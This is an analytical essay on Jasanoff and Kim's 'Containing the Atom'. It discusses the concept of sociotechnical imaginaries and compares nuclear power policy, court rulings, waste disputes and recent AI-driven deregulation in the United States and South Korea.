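# Jasanoff and Kim's "Containing the Atom" and the nuclear analogies for AI

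## What a sociotechnical imaginary is

In June 2009 Sheila Jasanoff, a professor at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Sang-Hyun Kim published *Containing the Atom* in the journal Minerva. The article compares how the United States and South Korea developed and regulated nuclear power. It introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary," which has since spread far beyond nuclear matters. Roughly, an imaginary is a shared vision of how people should live together that a nation builds into its scientific and technological projects. In Jasanoff and Kim's interpretation, the American state presented itself as the responsible keeper of a technology that could get out of control, while the South Korean state treated nuclear power as a means to national development. People who debate how to govern AI often take nuclear history as a guide, but the article does not discuss AI, so any lesson they draw from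 its comparison is their own inference.

"Nuclear" covers both weapons and power stations, which release energy by splitting heavy atoms in a chain reaction. A bomb needs concentrated uranium or plutonium and lets the reaction run away in a fraction of a second. A power reactor usually runs on much weaker fuel, holds the reaction steady and uses the heat to make electricity. It cannot explode like a nuclear bomb, though it can overheat and release radioactive material. The technologies remain linked because a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can enrich it further for bombs, and used reactor fuel contains plutonium. President Dwight Eisenhower also linked them politically in his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations in December 1953, which set a peaceful atom beside the destructive one. He "in effect split the atom a second time", according to *Resources*, a guide to source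 material from Jasanoff's own programme, the Harvard STS Program. Jasanoff and Kim write mainly about the peaceful atom, but the bomb is always in the background.

Jasanoff and Kim work in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how science, technology and society shape one another. STS researchers had looked closely at how scientists arrive at claims and how engineers settle on designs. They had rarely asked why governments and publics support one technology and oppose another, and Jasanoff and Kim thought this left the field with too little to say about political power. The US National Science Foundation funded a project to fill this gap, and the article came out of it. The grant proposal, *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, by Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling, describes a two-year study, starting in July 2007, of nuclear power, stem cells and cloning,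 and nanotechnology in the United States, South Korea and Germany. The 2009 article covers only nuclear power in the United States and South Korea.

Both documents build on an older idea of Jasanoff's, co-production. It holds that people make knowledge and technology in the same process in which they make social order, so that neither simply causes the other. In reactor safety, for example, a regulator needs calculations of accident risk to justify licensing a plant, and those calculations are authoritative only because a law has created a regulator with authority. But co-production doesn't explain why people built one order rather than any of the many others they could have built. *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, from the Harvard STS Program, explains that some visions of scientific and social order win support at the expense of others. The concept of an imaginary is meant to help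 explain which ones do.

### Three versions of the definition

In 2009 Jasanoff and Kim defined sociotechnical imaginaries as "collectively imagined forms of social life and social order reflected in the design ...".

"Collectively" rules out the private dreams of an engineer or a president. The grant proposal gives an example of a collective vision under strain. In 2005 the world learned that Hwang Woo-Suk, a celebrated South Korean cloning scientist, had fabricated results. In a poll afterwards, nearly 70 per cent of South Koreans wanted to give Hwang's team a second chance if it had the "indigenous technology" to carry on. Jasanoff and colleagues think the public knew about the fraud but weighed it against a hope for the nation's technological future, which foreign competitors might otherwise take.

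"Nation-specific" ties the idea to the state. "Containing the Atom" links imaginaries to how states choose priorities, spend money, build infrastructure, and tolerate or suppress dissent. In 2009, Jasanoff and Kim would not have been much interested in a vision that nobody with these powers acted on.

An imaginary also describes and prescribes at once, presenting a future as one the nation can and should attain. Jasanoff and Kim's example is Barack Obama, who invoked the Apollo programme in support of a new energy policy. Landing a few astronauts on the Moon has little in common with changing how a whole economy gets its power, but the comparison works because listeners already share a picture of the United States as a country that meets national tests by mastering technology. John F. Kennedy had offered that picture in his speeches of 1961 and 1962. A speaker who invokes Apollo can therefore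 imply that the country has done this sort of thing before and should do so again, while hardly needing to argue for either.

The definition changed between the proposal and the published paper. In the proposal, imaginaries "center on the development and fulfillment of innovative scientific and/or technological projects". "Containing the Atom", published in 2009, replaced "innovative" with "nation-specific", added "collectively", and described the vision as showing in the design of projects, not merely centring on them. Because of that last change, researchers should look for the vision in reactors, budgets and liability laws as well as in speeches. The change also creates a problem, because a researcher who infers the vision from a project cannot then use the vision to explain that project.

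Six years later, *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2015) redefined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". These visions rest on shared understandings of a social life and order "attainable through, and supportive of, advances in science and technology". The new definition is no longer limited to nations. Corporations, social movements and professional societies can also hold imaginaries, and one person's vision can become an imaginary once a community adopts it. The book has a chapter on the agricultural company Syngenta and another on South Korean social movements, neither of which would have fit the 2009 wording easily. Even so, nine of the thirteen case-study chapters have a country in the title.

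The newer version is stricter in other ways. A vision must have settled into institutions, and people must act it out in public. It must also be "desirable", which suits South Korea's hopes for nuclear power better than it suits an American vision organised around preventing disaster. The book accommodates the American kind by adding visions of "resistance against the undesirable". Rudek (2021) quotes this passage in *Capturing the invisible*, a review of how energy researchers use the concept. The 2009 wording fits the nuclear comparison better, and the article's evidence has to be judged against that wording.

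### What an imaginary is not

The Harvard programme distinguishes imaginaries from problem frames (ways of defining what is at issue in a dispute), policy agendas, master narratives and media packages. It describes both frames and agendas as more explicit than imaginaries and more closely tied to particular issues.

A policy agenda is explicit, and somebody is accountable for it. In 1968, for example, South Korea's Atomic Energy Commission issued a long-term plan for nuclear research, development and use. People can check the plan's targets and blame the commission if it misses them. The belief that nuclear technology would make the country strong is vaguer. No single office is responsible for it, and it could survive the failure of any particular plan.

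Master narratives, a term from the philosopher Jean-François Lyotard, are the grand stories a society uses to explain how it got to where it is. An example would be the story in which splitting the atom is the culmination of centuries of growing human mastery over nature. Such a story relies on memory. Eisenhower's 1953 speech also drew on the memory of Hiroshima, but it was mainly about a future that governments would have to build.

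The contrast with "media packages" matters most, because it involves a rival account of the same technology. In 1989 the sociologists William Gamson and Andrew Modigliani studied American media coverage of nuclear power and sorted it into packages, each with a central idea and its own metaphors, catchphrases and images. In the "runaway" package, nuclear power has escaped human control, which a newspaper can convey with the image of a genie out of its bottle. The American imaginary is very similar in content, but on Jasanoff and Kim's account an imaginary shows in government acts as well as in words. For example, Congress can cap what a reactor's operator must pay after an accident, and the Supreme Court can uphold the cap.

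They also dispute a finding by the sociologists Gamson and Modigliani, who had noted that the mushroom cloud rarely appeared in media coverage over a ten-year period that included the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. In a footnote, Jasanoff and Kim call this misleading and cite a Google image search that returned some 40,800 mushroom clouds. The search is weak evidence because it counted web pictures on any subject around 2009, while Gamson and Modigliani had counted images in coverage of nuclear power decades earlier. The footnote's better argument comes from the historian Spencer Weart, who held that people can connect reactors with bombs without anyone showing them the cloud. That may well be true, but an association that need never appear in the record is very hard to check, and imaginaries in general raise the same difficulty.

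### Comparing without looking for causes

Political scientists often compare countries to isolate a cause. They choose countries that are alike in most respects but differ in some outcome, then look for the one factor, or independent variable, that could explain the difference. Jasanoff and Kim say they are not doing this. Their two cases also could not isolate a cause, because the United States and South Korea differed in wealth, in military power, in political system for much of the period, and in who supplied reactors to whom.

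Jasanoff and Kim use interpretive comparison. They read each country's laws, speeches, official reports and controversies to work out what people there thought nuclear power was for and what they feared from it, then compare the two readings. According to the Harvard STS Program's *Methodological Pointers*, people inside a country no longer notice the most durable parts of an imaginary, and comparison with a second country makes those parts visible. For example, an American who assumes that arguments about reactors are naturally about safety can see from South Korea that they need not be. Jasanoff and Kim also treat "the national interest" as something people construct while they make technology policy, whereas much political science takes it as given.

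One weakness of "Containing the Atom" is that it uses different kinds of evidence for the two countries. Its notes cite four Supreme Court decisions from 1978 and 1983 for the United States, but rely on presidential addresses, newspapers and the official histories of nuclear institutes for South Korea. Lawsuits record disputes about danger and official histories record ambitions, so some of the contrast between the countries could come from the documents.

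Jasanoff and Kim say they are not after causes, yet they write in the abstract that the two imaginaries have "underwritten very different responses" to Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the anti-nuclear movement. "Underwritten" is a careful word, but it is hard not to read some causation into it.

### Objections and replies

Carol Bacchi, a political theorist known for a method of questioning how policies frame problems, worries in *Sociotechnical imaginaries and WPR* (2022) that the concept turns imaginaries into "things" that make things happen. She quotes a 2013 article in which Jasanoff and Kim call them "never strictly determinative of policy outcomes" but also powerful resources that help to shape how societies respond to innovation. The fullest reply to this worry is in *Renewing the Future* (2021), where Jasanoff and Simmet blame careless users of the concept. They argue that energy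 researchers treat an imaginary as if it appeared fully formed and drove events from outside. If it is a variable at all, they say, it is a "dependent" one, which people piece together from memories, images, habits and existing machines. This is a fair correction of the cruder studies, but it does not quite settle the worry, because an imaginary that helps shape a response still explains part of it, and readers can reasonably ask how much.

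A sharper objection is that the concept is circular. Carrigan (2021), in *The voyages of concepts*, examines the rule that a vision becomes an imaginary only once a community has adopted it. Carrigan suggests that communal adoption may be no different from many individuals coming to hold the same idea. If so, "communal" is just a label we give a vision after it has spread, and it doesn't explain why the vision spread. The best answer to this objection comes from visions that failed. Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne (2025), in *Shaping the future*, a review of 306 papers that use the concept, describe a study of technologies in Sweden for removing carbon dioxide from the air. Experts and some policymakers backed these technologies, but the vision did not take hold in the wider society. If a vision can have powerful backers and still fall short, then calling something an imaginary is a claim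 that could turn out false.

As evidence of the Korean vision, Jasanoff and Kim cite speeches that Park Chung Hee, who ruled South Korea from 1961 to 1979, gave in 1966 and 1967, more than a decade before Three Mile Island. So they did not have to infer the vision from the later reaction it is supposed to help explain, which would have been circular. The timing alone cannot show that the vision produced the reaction.

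Others object that the concept gives the state too much weight and treats nations as if they had one mind. Bacchi asks which "collective" is doing the imagining, and points out that talk of a single American political culture spread in the 1920s, when it helped to smooth over strikes and riots. Carrigan adds that Jasanoff allows for competition between imaginaries but hardly for competition within one. The 2015 definition partly answers this objection by allowing that other groups can hold imaginaries, and the Harvard STS Program's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries* lists Greenpeace, IBM and the Gates Foundation among them. Jasanoff and Simmet say that the 2009 article was always meant to ask how "everyday people" come to accept a national vision. The article falls short of this aim. Jasanoff and Kim set mass media and popular culture aside as beyond its scope,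 and for popular consent under Park they point to Korean historians. The vision they document at first hand is mostly that of officials, judges and organised opponents.

The most common complaint is that the idea is vague. Rudek finds it "difficult to capture" and notes that the definition doesn't explain how an imaginary emerges or why one comes to dominate another. Biegon, Ølgaard and Watts (2026), in *Interrogating the imaginary turn*, find the same problem in research on war and security, where the idea is newer. Scholars there have adopted the term faster than they have worked out its meaning, and have largely neglected method. Jasanoff's programme replies that useful concepts are elastic. "Democracy" meant one thing in ancient Athens and another in 1920, and nobody proposes to drop it. Jasanoff and Simmet agree that loose use can ruin a concept, and their remedy is more disciplined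 use. This is reasonable up to a point, but people who disagree about democracy can still count votes, and imaginaries have no comparable measure.

The Harvard guide gives no test that would lead two researchers, working separately, to the same imaginary. It lists places to look (documents, images, interviews, controversies, films), recommends combining several of them, and warns that official texts favour elites. The programme advises wide reading, reflection and practice for deciding when to use the concept at all, but gives no test for that either.

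The project's history shows why one would be useful. In its proposal, the team predicted what it would find in each country's science policy as a whole. For South Korea it expected a drive to catch up through technology, and the nuclear study found much the same. For the United States it expected faith in steady technological progress, with over-regulation listed among the dangers, but the nuclear study found a state promising to contain a dangerous technology. The American result may mean that the evidence was able to correct the team's interpretation, or that a country as large and divided as the United States would have supplied material for either reading.

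## The United States: nuclear power as a danger to be contained

Jasanoff and Kim's account of the United States starts with Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 8 December 1953. The Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device that August, and Eisenhower spent much of the speech describing the destruction both sides could now cause. He then proposed that governments give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would use it for farming, medicine and electricity. In *Containing the Atom*, Jasanoff and Kim read the speech as an attempt to contain the military atom, the image of the United States as a runaway power, and fear. That image was a concern because the United States was the only country that had dropped atomic bombs on people.

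The laws and court rulings came later. Jasanoff's (2019) lecture slides, *Between Dread and Denial*, list them and name what each one contains, such as liability, conflicts of interest, waste or "nuclear fear". The list is so varied that almost anything a government does about a dangerous technology could count as containing something, so it matters what Congress and the judges decided.

### Liability for accidents

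In 1954 Congress ended the government's monopoly on nuclear power and invited private companies in. Utilities and manufacturers told Congress in 1956 and 1957 that they would not build reactors unless it limited their liability for accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set the limit at $560 million per accident. By 1978, if an accident had reached that limit, the owners of the 63 licensed private plants would have paid $315 million, private insurers $140 million and the federal government $105 million.

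Jasanoff's slides describe the act as containing liability through "national assumption of risk". This description fits 1957, when the government agreed to cover $500 million of the total, better than 1978. It also leaves out the people an accident would injure, who would bear any losses above the limit unless Congress approved more compensation.

In 1973 an environmental group, a labour union and 40 people living near Duke Power's planned reactors in the Carolinas challenged the act. They won at trial. According to a summary in the Environmental Law Reporter, the trial court found a real probability of an accident that would cost more than $560 million, and found that the government's Reactor Safety Study underestimated the risk of a catastrophe.

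The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 1978. Chief Justice Warren Burger treated the limit as ordinary economic regulation, which judges strike down only if Congress acted irrationally. He conceded that any figure would be arbitrary, but he thought an accident was extremely unlikely to cause damage above the limit. He also noted that Congress had committed itself to take whatever further action proved necessary if one did.

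To hear the case, the Court had to find that the reactors would injure their neighbours. It relied on the warm water the plants would discharge into two lakes, and did not decide whether living in fear of an accident would have been enough. Justice Potter Stewart objected that the temperature of a lake has nothing to do with compensation for a meltdown. Environmental Law Reporter made much the same point in the title of its 1978 article, *Supreme Court Jumps Standing Hurdles to Uphold Price-Anderson Act*.

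### Waste

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. When the Vermont Yankee plant applied for an operating licence, the Natural Resources Defense Council wanted the hearing to cover the plant's radioactive waste, but the licensing board refused. The Atomic Energy Commission, which at the time both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wrote a rule that quantified the environmental effects of the fuel cycle for all reactors. Opponents could submit evidence and speak, but they could not cross-examine the commission's experts. A federal appeals court struck down the part of the rule on waste in 1976, mainly because it thought these procedures were inadequate.

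Justice William Rehnquist (1978), in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, wrote for a 7–0 Court that judges may almost never require more procedures than Congress has written into law. Environmental Law Reporter's *Vermont Yankee* (1978) quotes the Court's rebuke to the appeals judges for "judicial intervention run riot". But Rehnquist also noted that the plant would produce well over 100 pounds of nuclear waste a year, some of which would need isolation for hundreds of thousands of years. He sent the rule back so that the appeals court could decide whether the evidence supported it.

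The dispute returned to the Supreme Court as Baltimore Gas in 1983. By then Congress had split the old commission and given its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC told licensing boards to assume that buried waste would never leak. It expected the waste to be buried in a bed of salt several hundred metres down. It admitted that water might get in but judged this improbable, and called the evidence that it could find a suitable site "tentative but favorable". Environmental Law Reporter (1983) records that one side saw this "zero release" assumption as a single figure in a table of cautious estimates, while the other saw it as a promise that the waste would have no effect on humanity for at least 250,000 years.

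The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the assumption 8–0. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor stressed that the NRC used it only to license individual reactors. Elsewhere in the table, the NRC had pessimistically assumed that all the radioactive gas in the spent fuel would escape before the repository was sealed. No party seriously disputed that the country would probably find a way to store waste without leaks, and no one suggested that the effects would be trivial if it did not.

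The country still has no such repository for spent fuel from power stations. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate. The standard required the site to isolate waste for 10,000 years, and the government had spent $7 billion on analysis by 2003, according to Jasanoff and Kim. In 2004 a federal appeals court rejected the 10,000-year cut-off because the National Academy of Sciences had advised that the highest radiation doses might come later. The Environmental Protection Agency extended the period to a million years in 2008. According to Jasanoff's slides *Nuclear Risk, STS, and the Democratic Imagination* (2021), the Obama administration moved to abandon the project in 2010, and an attempt to fund it again failed in committee in 2019.

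Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste repository in Nevada, is the strongest American evidence for Jasanoff and Kim's argument. The federal government had promised to contain the waste for longer than any government has lasted, and Nevada could always ask for more proof that it would stay contained.

### Public fear and the calculation of risk

Jasanoff and Kim argue that officials came to treat the public itself as something to contain. Quantitative risk assessment, which is central to their argument, estimates a danger by combining the probability of a harm with its size. An accident that has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year and would kill 1,000 people scores the same as one that has a one-in-a-thousand chance and would kill one person. Officials can then compare reactors with dams or car crashes on a single scale. Many people feel that the two accidents are not equivalent,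 but the calculation leaves out their reasons.

*Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) is a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. It traces the method to the engineer Chauncey Starr, who set out a framework for it in 1969. Fallout from weapons tests had made Americans wary of radiation from any source, and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to restore confidence in reactors. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 applied Starr's approach. Its analysts estimated the chance that a reactor core would melt, the chance that radiation would then escape the surrounding building, and the illness and death that would follow.

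Jasanoff's 2021 slides connect this way of working with what STS researchers call the deficit model, the idea that people fear a technology because they don't know enough about it. If officials treat the experts' estimate as the real risk, they will see any greater fear as a mistake, and will want to correct the public's fear before they reconsider the reactor.

But Starr did not think numbers could determine which risks were acceptable. He held that a society's tolerance for risk depends on public values, which analysts would have to take into account. Analysts also used the method to find weaknesses in reactors. The NRC had moved away from the Reactor Safety Study by early 1979, after critics pointed out that it used poor data and left out causes of accidents, such as earthquakes. The NRC took up risk assessment again after the accident at Three Mile Island, which was of a type the study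 had rated among the most probable.

The main legal evidence that officials tried to contain fear is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). When Unit 2 at Three Mile Island had its accident on 28 March 1979, Unit 1 was shut down for refuelling, and the NRC kept it closed until the agency could decide whether the reactor was safe to run. Local residents argued that a restart would itself do harm. They described anxiety, helplessness, skin rashes and aggravated ulcers, and expected doctors, teachers and businesses to avoid the area. The NRC declined to take evidence on any of this, and the residents sued under the National Environmental Policy Act.

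The Court ruled against them unanimously, but on narrower grounds than Jasanoff and Kim's account of the case implies. All the parties accepted that damage to mental health can count under the act. The Court rejected a particular chain of causes, in which a restart creates a risk, residents perceive the risk, and the perception makes them ill. Rehnquist wrote that a risk is "by definition, unrealized in the physical world", so illness caused by perceiving one is too remote from any change in the physical environment. Justice William Brennan, concurring, contrasted this with psychological injury from the direct sensory impact of a physical change.

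The rest of Rehnquist's reasoning fits Jasanoff and Kim's argument better. He doubted that agencies could distinguish people whose fear had made them ill from people who merely disliked a policy, and he said that policy disagreements belonged in the political process. This was a poor answer for a resident with ulcers, since it treated a medical complaint as a political opinion. But in a footnote he wrote that the residents "perceive" a much greater risk than the NRC and its staff perceive, so he didn't treat the NRC's estimate as the truth and the residents' as an illusion.

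The political process was also a real alternative. In 1976 California banned new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. On 20 April 1983, one day after ruling against the residents of Three Mile Island, the Supreme Court upheld the ban without dissent on the ground that a state may refuse reactors for economic reasons. This ruling is not among the four that Jasanoff and Kim cite, and it complicates their argument. Judges and regulators kept public fear out of licensing hearings, but the public could still stop new reactors in the country's most populous state.

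### Reactors and bombs

In Jasanoff and Kim's account, the American state and American society agreed on containing nuclear power but not on containing nuclear weapons. One reason is that a reactor's owner, regulator and neighbours would all like it to be less dangerous, even if they disagree about how much to pay for that. A weapon, however, is useful to the government that owns it because it is dangerous. Eisenhower's government relied on the nuclear threat to deter the Soviet Union, so the American arsenal grew from about 1,000 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960, while he was promoting the peaceful atom. Many Americans objected, and in June 1982 a vast crowd marched through New York to demand a freeze on nuclear arms.

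Opponents of nuclear weapons also had far fewer places to be heard than opponents of reactors. A company needs a public licence to run a reactor, so its critics can demand a hearing. But when a group in Hawaii asked the Navy for an environmental study of storing nuclear weapons there, the Supreme Court ruled in 1981 that the Navy did not have to publish one, because it was secret whether any were stored there.

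Jasanoff and Kim find a similar difference in the handling of nuclear waste. They write that the Department of Energy planned a repository in New Mexico for weapons-programme waste without "needing to placate civilian populations". The repository opened in March 1999, but containment there was no more certain. The department had to design permanent markers to warn off future diggers, and in February 2014 a drum of waste burst and closed the site for almost three years.

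### Did containment stop reactor building?

Jasanoff and Kim argue that containment brought American nuclear power close to paralysis. For about 30 years after 1978, no American utility ordered a new reactor. But an economic explanation fits the timing better. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, and the cancellations were well under way before the accident at Three Mile Island. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7 per cent a year, but after the oil shock of 1973 the rate fell by more than half, so utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had ordered. A reactor also earns nothing until it is finished, so its cost depends heavily on interest rates, and in 1980 American banks were charging even their best customers more than 20 per cent.

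The courts are also hard to blame, because the side that wanted reactors won all four cases that Jasanoff and Kim cite. The Vermont Yankee ruling also covered two reactors that Consumers Power was building at Midland, Michigan. The company won in the Supreme Court in 1978 but gave up on the reactors in 1984, after it had spent about $4 billion and the ground had sunk under some of the buildings.

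However, costs and regulation are linked. In a thesis at the California Institute of Technology, Cohen (1979) statistically analyzed plants licensed between 1967 and 1978 and concluded that public participation had a major effect on licensing and on what plants cost. She traced the effect to the regulator's inability to settle how much risk society should accept. If she is right, some of the construction costs in the economic explanation resulted from an unresolved argument about danger, which is close to what Jasanoff and Kim mean.

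Orsini (2024), in *The Nuclear Anthropocene and the Myth of Containment in the U.S*, reverses Jasanoff and Kim's claim, arguing that containment is a myth that served to expand commercial nuclear power. Orsini's example is the Price-Anderson Act. The act's history supports this argument, since the industry had said that it would not build nuclear plants without such a law.

Weak demand and high interest rates probably explain most of the collapse in orders, because both coincided with it and would have hurt any large power station. Containment explains the deadlock over waste much better, and it added an unknown amount to the cost of construction. "Paralysis" is too strong a word for the industry as a whole. Utilities finished dozens of reactors after Three Mile Island, Unit 1 there restarted in 1985, and in 2009 the United States had 104 working reactors, more than any other country.

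### Reactors and rules since 2009

In February 2012, less than a year after the Fukushima accident, the NRC licensed two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia over its chairman's dissent. They began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost roughly $35 billion, compared with an early estimate of $14 billion. In South Carolina, utilities abandoned a similar pair in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. The only other American reactor to open in this period was Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, which started up in 2016, 43 years after construction began.

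Companies have since moved to reopen closed reactors. In August 2025 the NRC allowed the Palisades plant in Michigan, shut since 2022, to return to operating status. Constellation, a power company, had announced in September 2024 that it would reopen Three Mile Island Unit 1, which it had closed in 2019 because the plant was losing money. Microsoft agreed to buy the power for 20 years to match the consumption of its data centres. The local residents had fought an earlier restart of this reactor in the Supreme Court.

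AI companies have asked for between 5 and 50 gigawatts of extra power by 2028, according to Guerra and Khlaaf. A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop, so new reactors cannot meet that request. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that this mismatch has created pressure to loosen safety rules.

Their main evidence is the executive orders that President Donald Trump signed on 23 May 2025. One gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor of any type. It also directs the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, which holds that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose and that no dose is free of risk. The rule that operators keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" rests on that model. Another order sets a target of ten large reactors under construction by 2030 and refers to a global race in AI.

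Guerra and Khlaaf also worry about who makes decisions on nuclear safety. A February 2025 order had already put the NRC's rules under review by the White House budget office. The May orders involve the Departments of Defense and Energy in setting radiation limits. The Department of Energy can now authorise some test reactors without an NRC licence, and when their designers later apply for one, the NRC will focus on whatever is new. The orders also promote exemptions from environmental review for reactors on federal sites and class AI data centres at Energy Department facilities as critical defence facilities. These changes would move some reactors away from the public hearings that civilian nuclear power has had and towards the secrecy that surrounds weapons.

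Guerra and Khlaaf also object to plans by Microsoft and others to draft licensing documents with language models. They argue that an applicant writes a safety case to work out why a plant is safe, and that generating the text skips that reasoning. They are less persuasive when they call such uses of AI "impossible", since an engineer can reason about a machine-written draft.

In the order on the NRC, Trump argued for faster licensing. He complained that only two of the reactors it had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation, and blamed the regulator for guarding against remote risks while ignoring the harm of having too little nuclear power. That harm is real, because coal plants kill people through air pollution even in normal operation. Critics of the linear model also dispute the science of low doses, saying that the evidence of harm below 100 millisieverts is weak or inconclusive.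 Guerra and Khlaaf accept that risks at low doses are complex to estimate, but they accuse recent critics of cherry-picking studies. They argue that no rival model is supported by robust human data and that the main international bodies still recommend the linear model.

Both sides claim too much. Vogtle's owners applied for their licence in 2008, waited about four years for it, then took more than eleven to finish the second reactor. An 18-month limit would have saved them two and a half years out of sixteen. The limit might matter more for small new designs, but the NRC knows least about those. AI did not start the campaign for looser rules. In June 2024 the Senate voted 88 to 2 for the ADVANCE Act, which directed the NRC to stop limiting nuclear power unnecessarily, and scientists had been arguing about the linear model for decades.

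The 2009 account now fits American institutions better than it fits what American leaders say nuclear power is for. Utilities still keep spent fuel at their plants because the country has no repository for it, and in 2024 Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act to 2065. But Trump presents reactors as a way to win a race and treats the regulator's caution as the problem. By Jasanoff and Kim's definition, a president's view is an imaginary only if many others share it. The Senate vote suggests that much of this view was already widely shared before Trump returned to office. Public support for nuclear energy also rose in Gallup's polls, from 44 per cent in 2016 to 61 per cent in 2025.

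## South Korea: nuclear power as national development, and how the two countries compare

Many Koreans first heard of atomic energy as the force that had ended Japanese rule. *An Atomic Age Unleashed* (Kramer, 2023) describes early Korean accounts that treated the bombings as emancipation and left out the tens of thousands of Korean victims in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. While Americans were learning to dread the bomb, a column in the newspaper Donga-ilbo on 1 January 1947 presented it as a lesson in what science could do for a nation. The column was part of a series on "reconstructing the fatherland" through science.

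Rhee Syngman, South Korea's first president, spoke at an Atoms for Peace exhibition in Seoul in September 1956, three years after the Korean War. He linked the atom to freedom and to reunification with the North. The physicist Yoon Se-Won later recalled that Rhee asked him in 1957 whether the country could build atomic bombs.

Park Chung Hee, who seized power in 1961, tied nuclear power to economic growth. When he rewrote the constitution in 1972 to stay in office, he added a clause directing the state to promote science and technology for the sake of the economy. Work on the first power reactor, Kori-1, had begun in 1970. The American company Westinghouse built it on a turnkey contract, delivering a finished plant that Korean engineers had little part in designing. Park's government wanted Korean companies to do more of the work on later reactors, and their share grew with each order.

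### The bomb and the standard reactor

Park also tried to build a bomb. According to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, his government decided in 1972 to make it with plutonium. For this it wanted Canadian heavy-water reactors, which run on natural uranium and can be refuelled without shutting down. This lets an operator remove used fuel early, when its plutonium is best suited to weapons. India tested a bomb in May 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Canada then tightened its terms, and to secure the sale of a reactor, South Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, promising not to build nuclear weapons.

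South Korea also needed a plant to separate plutonium from used fuel. TIME's *Radioactive Slips* recounts that it had almost bought one from France by 1976, when the United States pressed it to stop. Kim Chul, who headed the project, kept the blueprints in his study and told the magazine, "We should own that technology".

Jang, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that these military ambitions also drove civilian research and investment, and that economics alone cannot explain the industry. This history was less peaceful than "atoms for development", Jasanoff and Kim's name for the Korean vision, suggests. The vision could still include a bomb, because its aims were national strength and self-reliance. But a researcher who looked only at the Canadian reactors and the French plant could reasonably conclude that Park wanted a weapon and used electricity as cover.

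The later Korean Standard Nuclear Power plant is better evidence of nuclear power as national development. Korean engineers adapted it from an American design, and the state utility built several from the 1990s on. Under a 1994 deal between Washington and Pyongyang, an international consortium agreed to build two of these reactors in North Korea. *Containing the Atom* notes that the plan was popular in the South even among many anti-nuclear activists, who hoped it would ease tension and hardship. The consortium abandoned the project in 2006.

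### Safety came second

In 1975 South Korea limited liability for a nuclear accident to 3 billion won, or $6.2 million. The American limit was 90 times higher. Average income in the United States was only about twelve times the Korean figure, so South Korea's poverty does not explain the whole gap. The government raised the limit to 6 billion won in 1987 and 50 billion in 2001. By then the Korean limit was worth about $40 million and the American total was $10 billion, although Korean incomes had risen to about a third of American ones. The comparison is a little unfair, since most of the American money would come from a pool of about 100 reactors and South Korea had far fewer. Even so, the South Korean government chose not to cover more of the risk itself, though it could have.

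The South Korean government also put development first when it organised safety inspection. In 1981 it created a nuclear safety centre inside the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, whose job was to develop nuclear technology. It made the centre a separate institute only in 1990, fifteen years after the United States had separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation.

The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 ended nuclear programmes in some countries, but South Korean planners saw it partly as a chance to buy reactors on better terms. Reactor makers had already gone years without a new American order, and Chernobyl left them with even fewer customers elsewhere. South Korea wanted two more reactors, Yŏnggwang-3 and -4, and could demand that the winning bidder also hand over its design knowledge. The American company Combustion Engineering agreed, and its design became the basis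 of the Korean standard reactor.

Opponents objected to the deal on both safety and political grounds. American writers had argued since the early 1980s that the US government was using cheap export loans to dump reactors on South Korea and keep Westinghouse in business. Korean activists repeated the accusation, and the two reactors became a major topic in the National Assembly in 1988. The science ministry responded by inviting experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency to examine the design. Like the planners, the activists who complained of dumping cared about whether the reactors made South Korea more dependent.

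### Democracy and nuclear waste

Mass protests in 1987 forced the military government to accept free elections. South Koreans could then oppose nuclear projects openly, and they were most successful in opposing waste sites. In 1990 residents of Anmyŏn Island rose up against a secret plan to store waste there, and the government dropped it. Two years later the government set up a foundation to calm public fears. It then chose the small island of Kurŏp as a waste site, but abandoned that plan in 1995 after protests and the discovery of an active fault nearby.

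In 2003 the head of Buan, a rural county in the south-west, volunteered one of the county's islands without the residents' consent. Months of protest followed, some of it violent. In February 2004 the residents organised their own vote. Turnout was 72 per cent, and about 92 per cent of voters rejected the site. The government gave up on Buan and offered any willing host $300 million, an annual fee of $8.5 million and the headquarters of the state nuclear company, letting several places compete by referendum. Kyŏngju, which already had reactors, won in November 2005 with almost 90 per cent in favour.

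*A Site of Bounded Imaginaries* compares how nuclear experts, environmental activists and Buan residents on both sides of the conflict described it afterwards. Residents publicly expressed their own ideas of a good society, but these never spread to the rest of the nation. The study calls the inclusiveness of Korean nuclear governance "partial", and warns that conflict will remain latent until somebody recognises and compensates for what happened to places like Buan. Its finding also exposes a gap in the 2009 article, because Jasanoff and Kim's original definition would hardly count the residents' vision as an imaginary when no national project came of it.

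Park and Sovacool (2018), in *The contested politics of the Asian atom*, explain the acceptance of nuclear sites with little reference to national visions. They studied two places in South Korea, one of them Kyŏngju, and two in Japan. They argue that nuclear facilities go to remote, poor and politically weak communities, which come to depend on them and so turn pro-nuclear. This fits Kyŏngju well, since a town that votes for a waste site worth $300 million may want the money without having any particular view of the nation's future.

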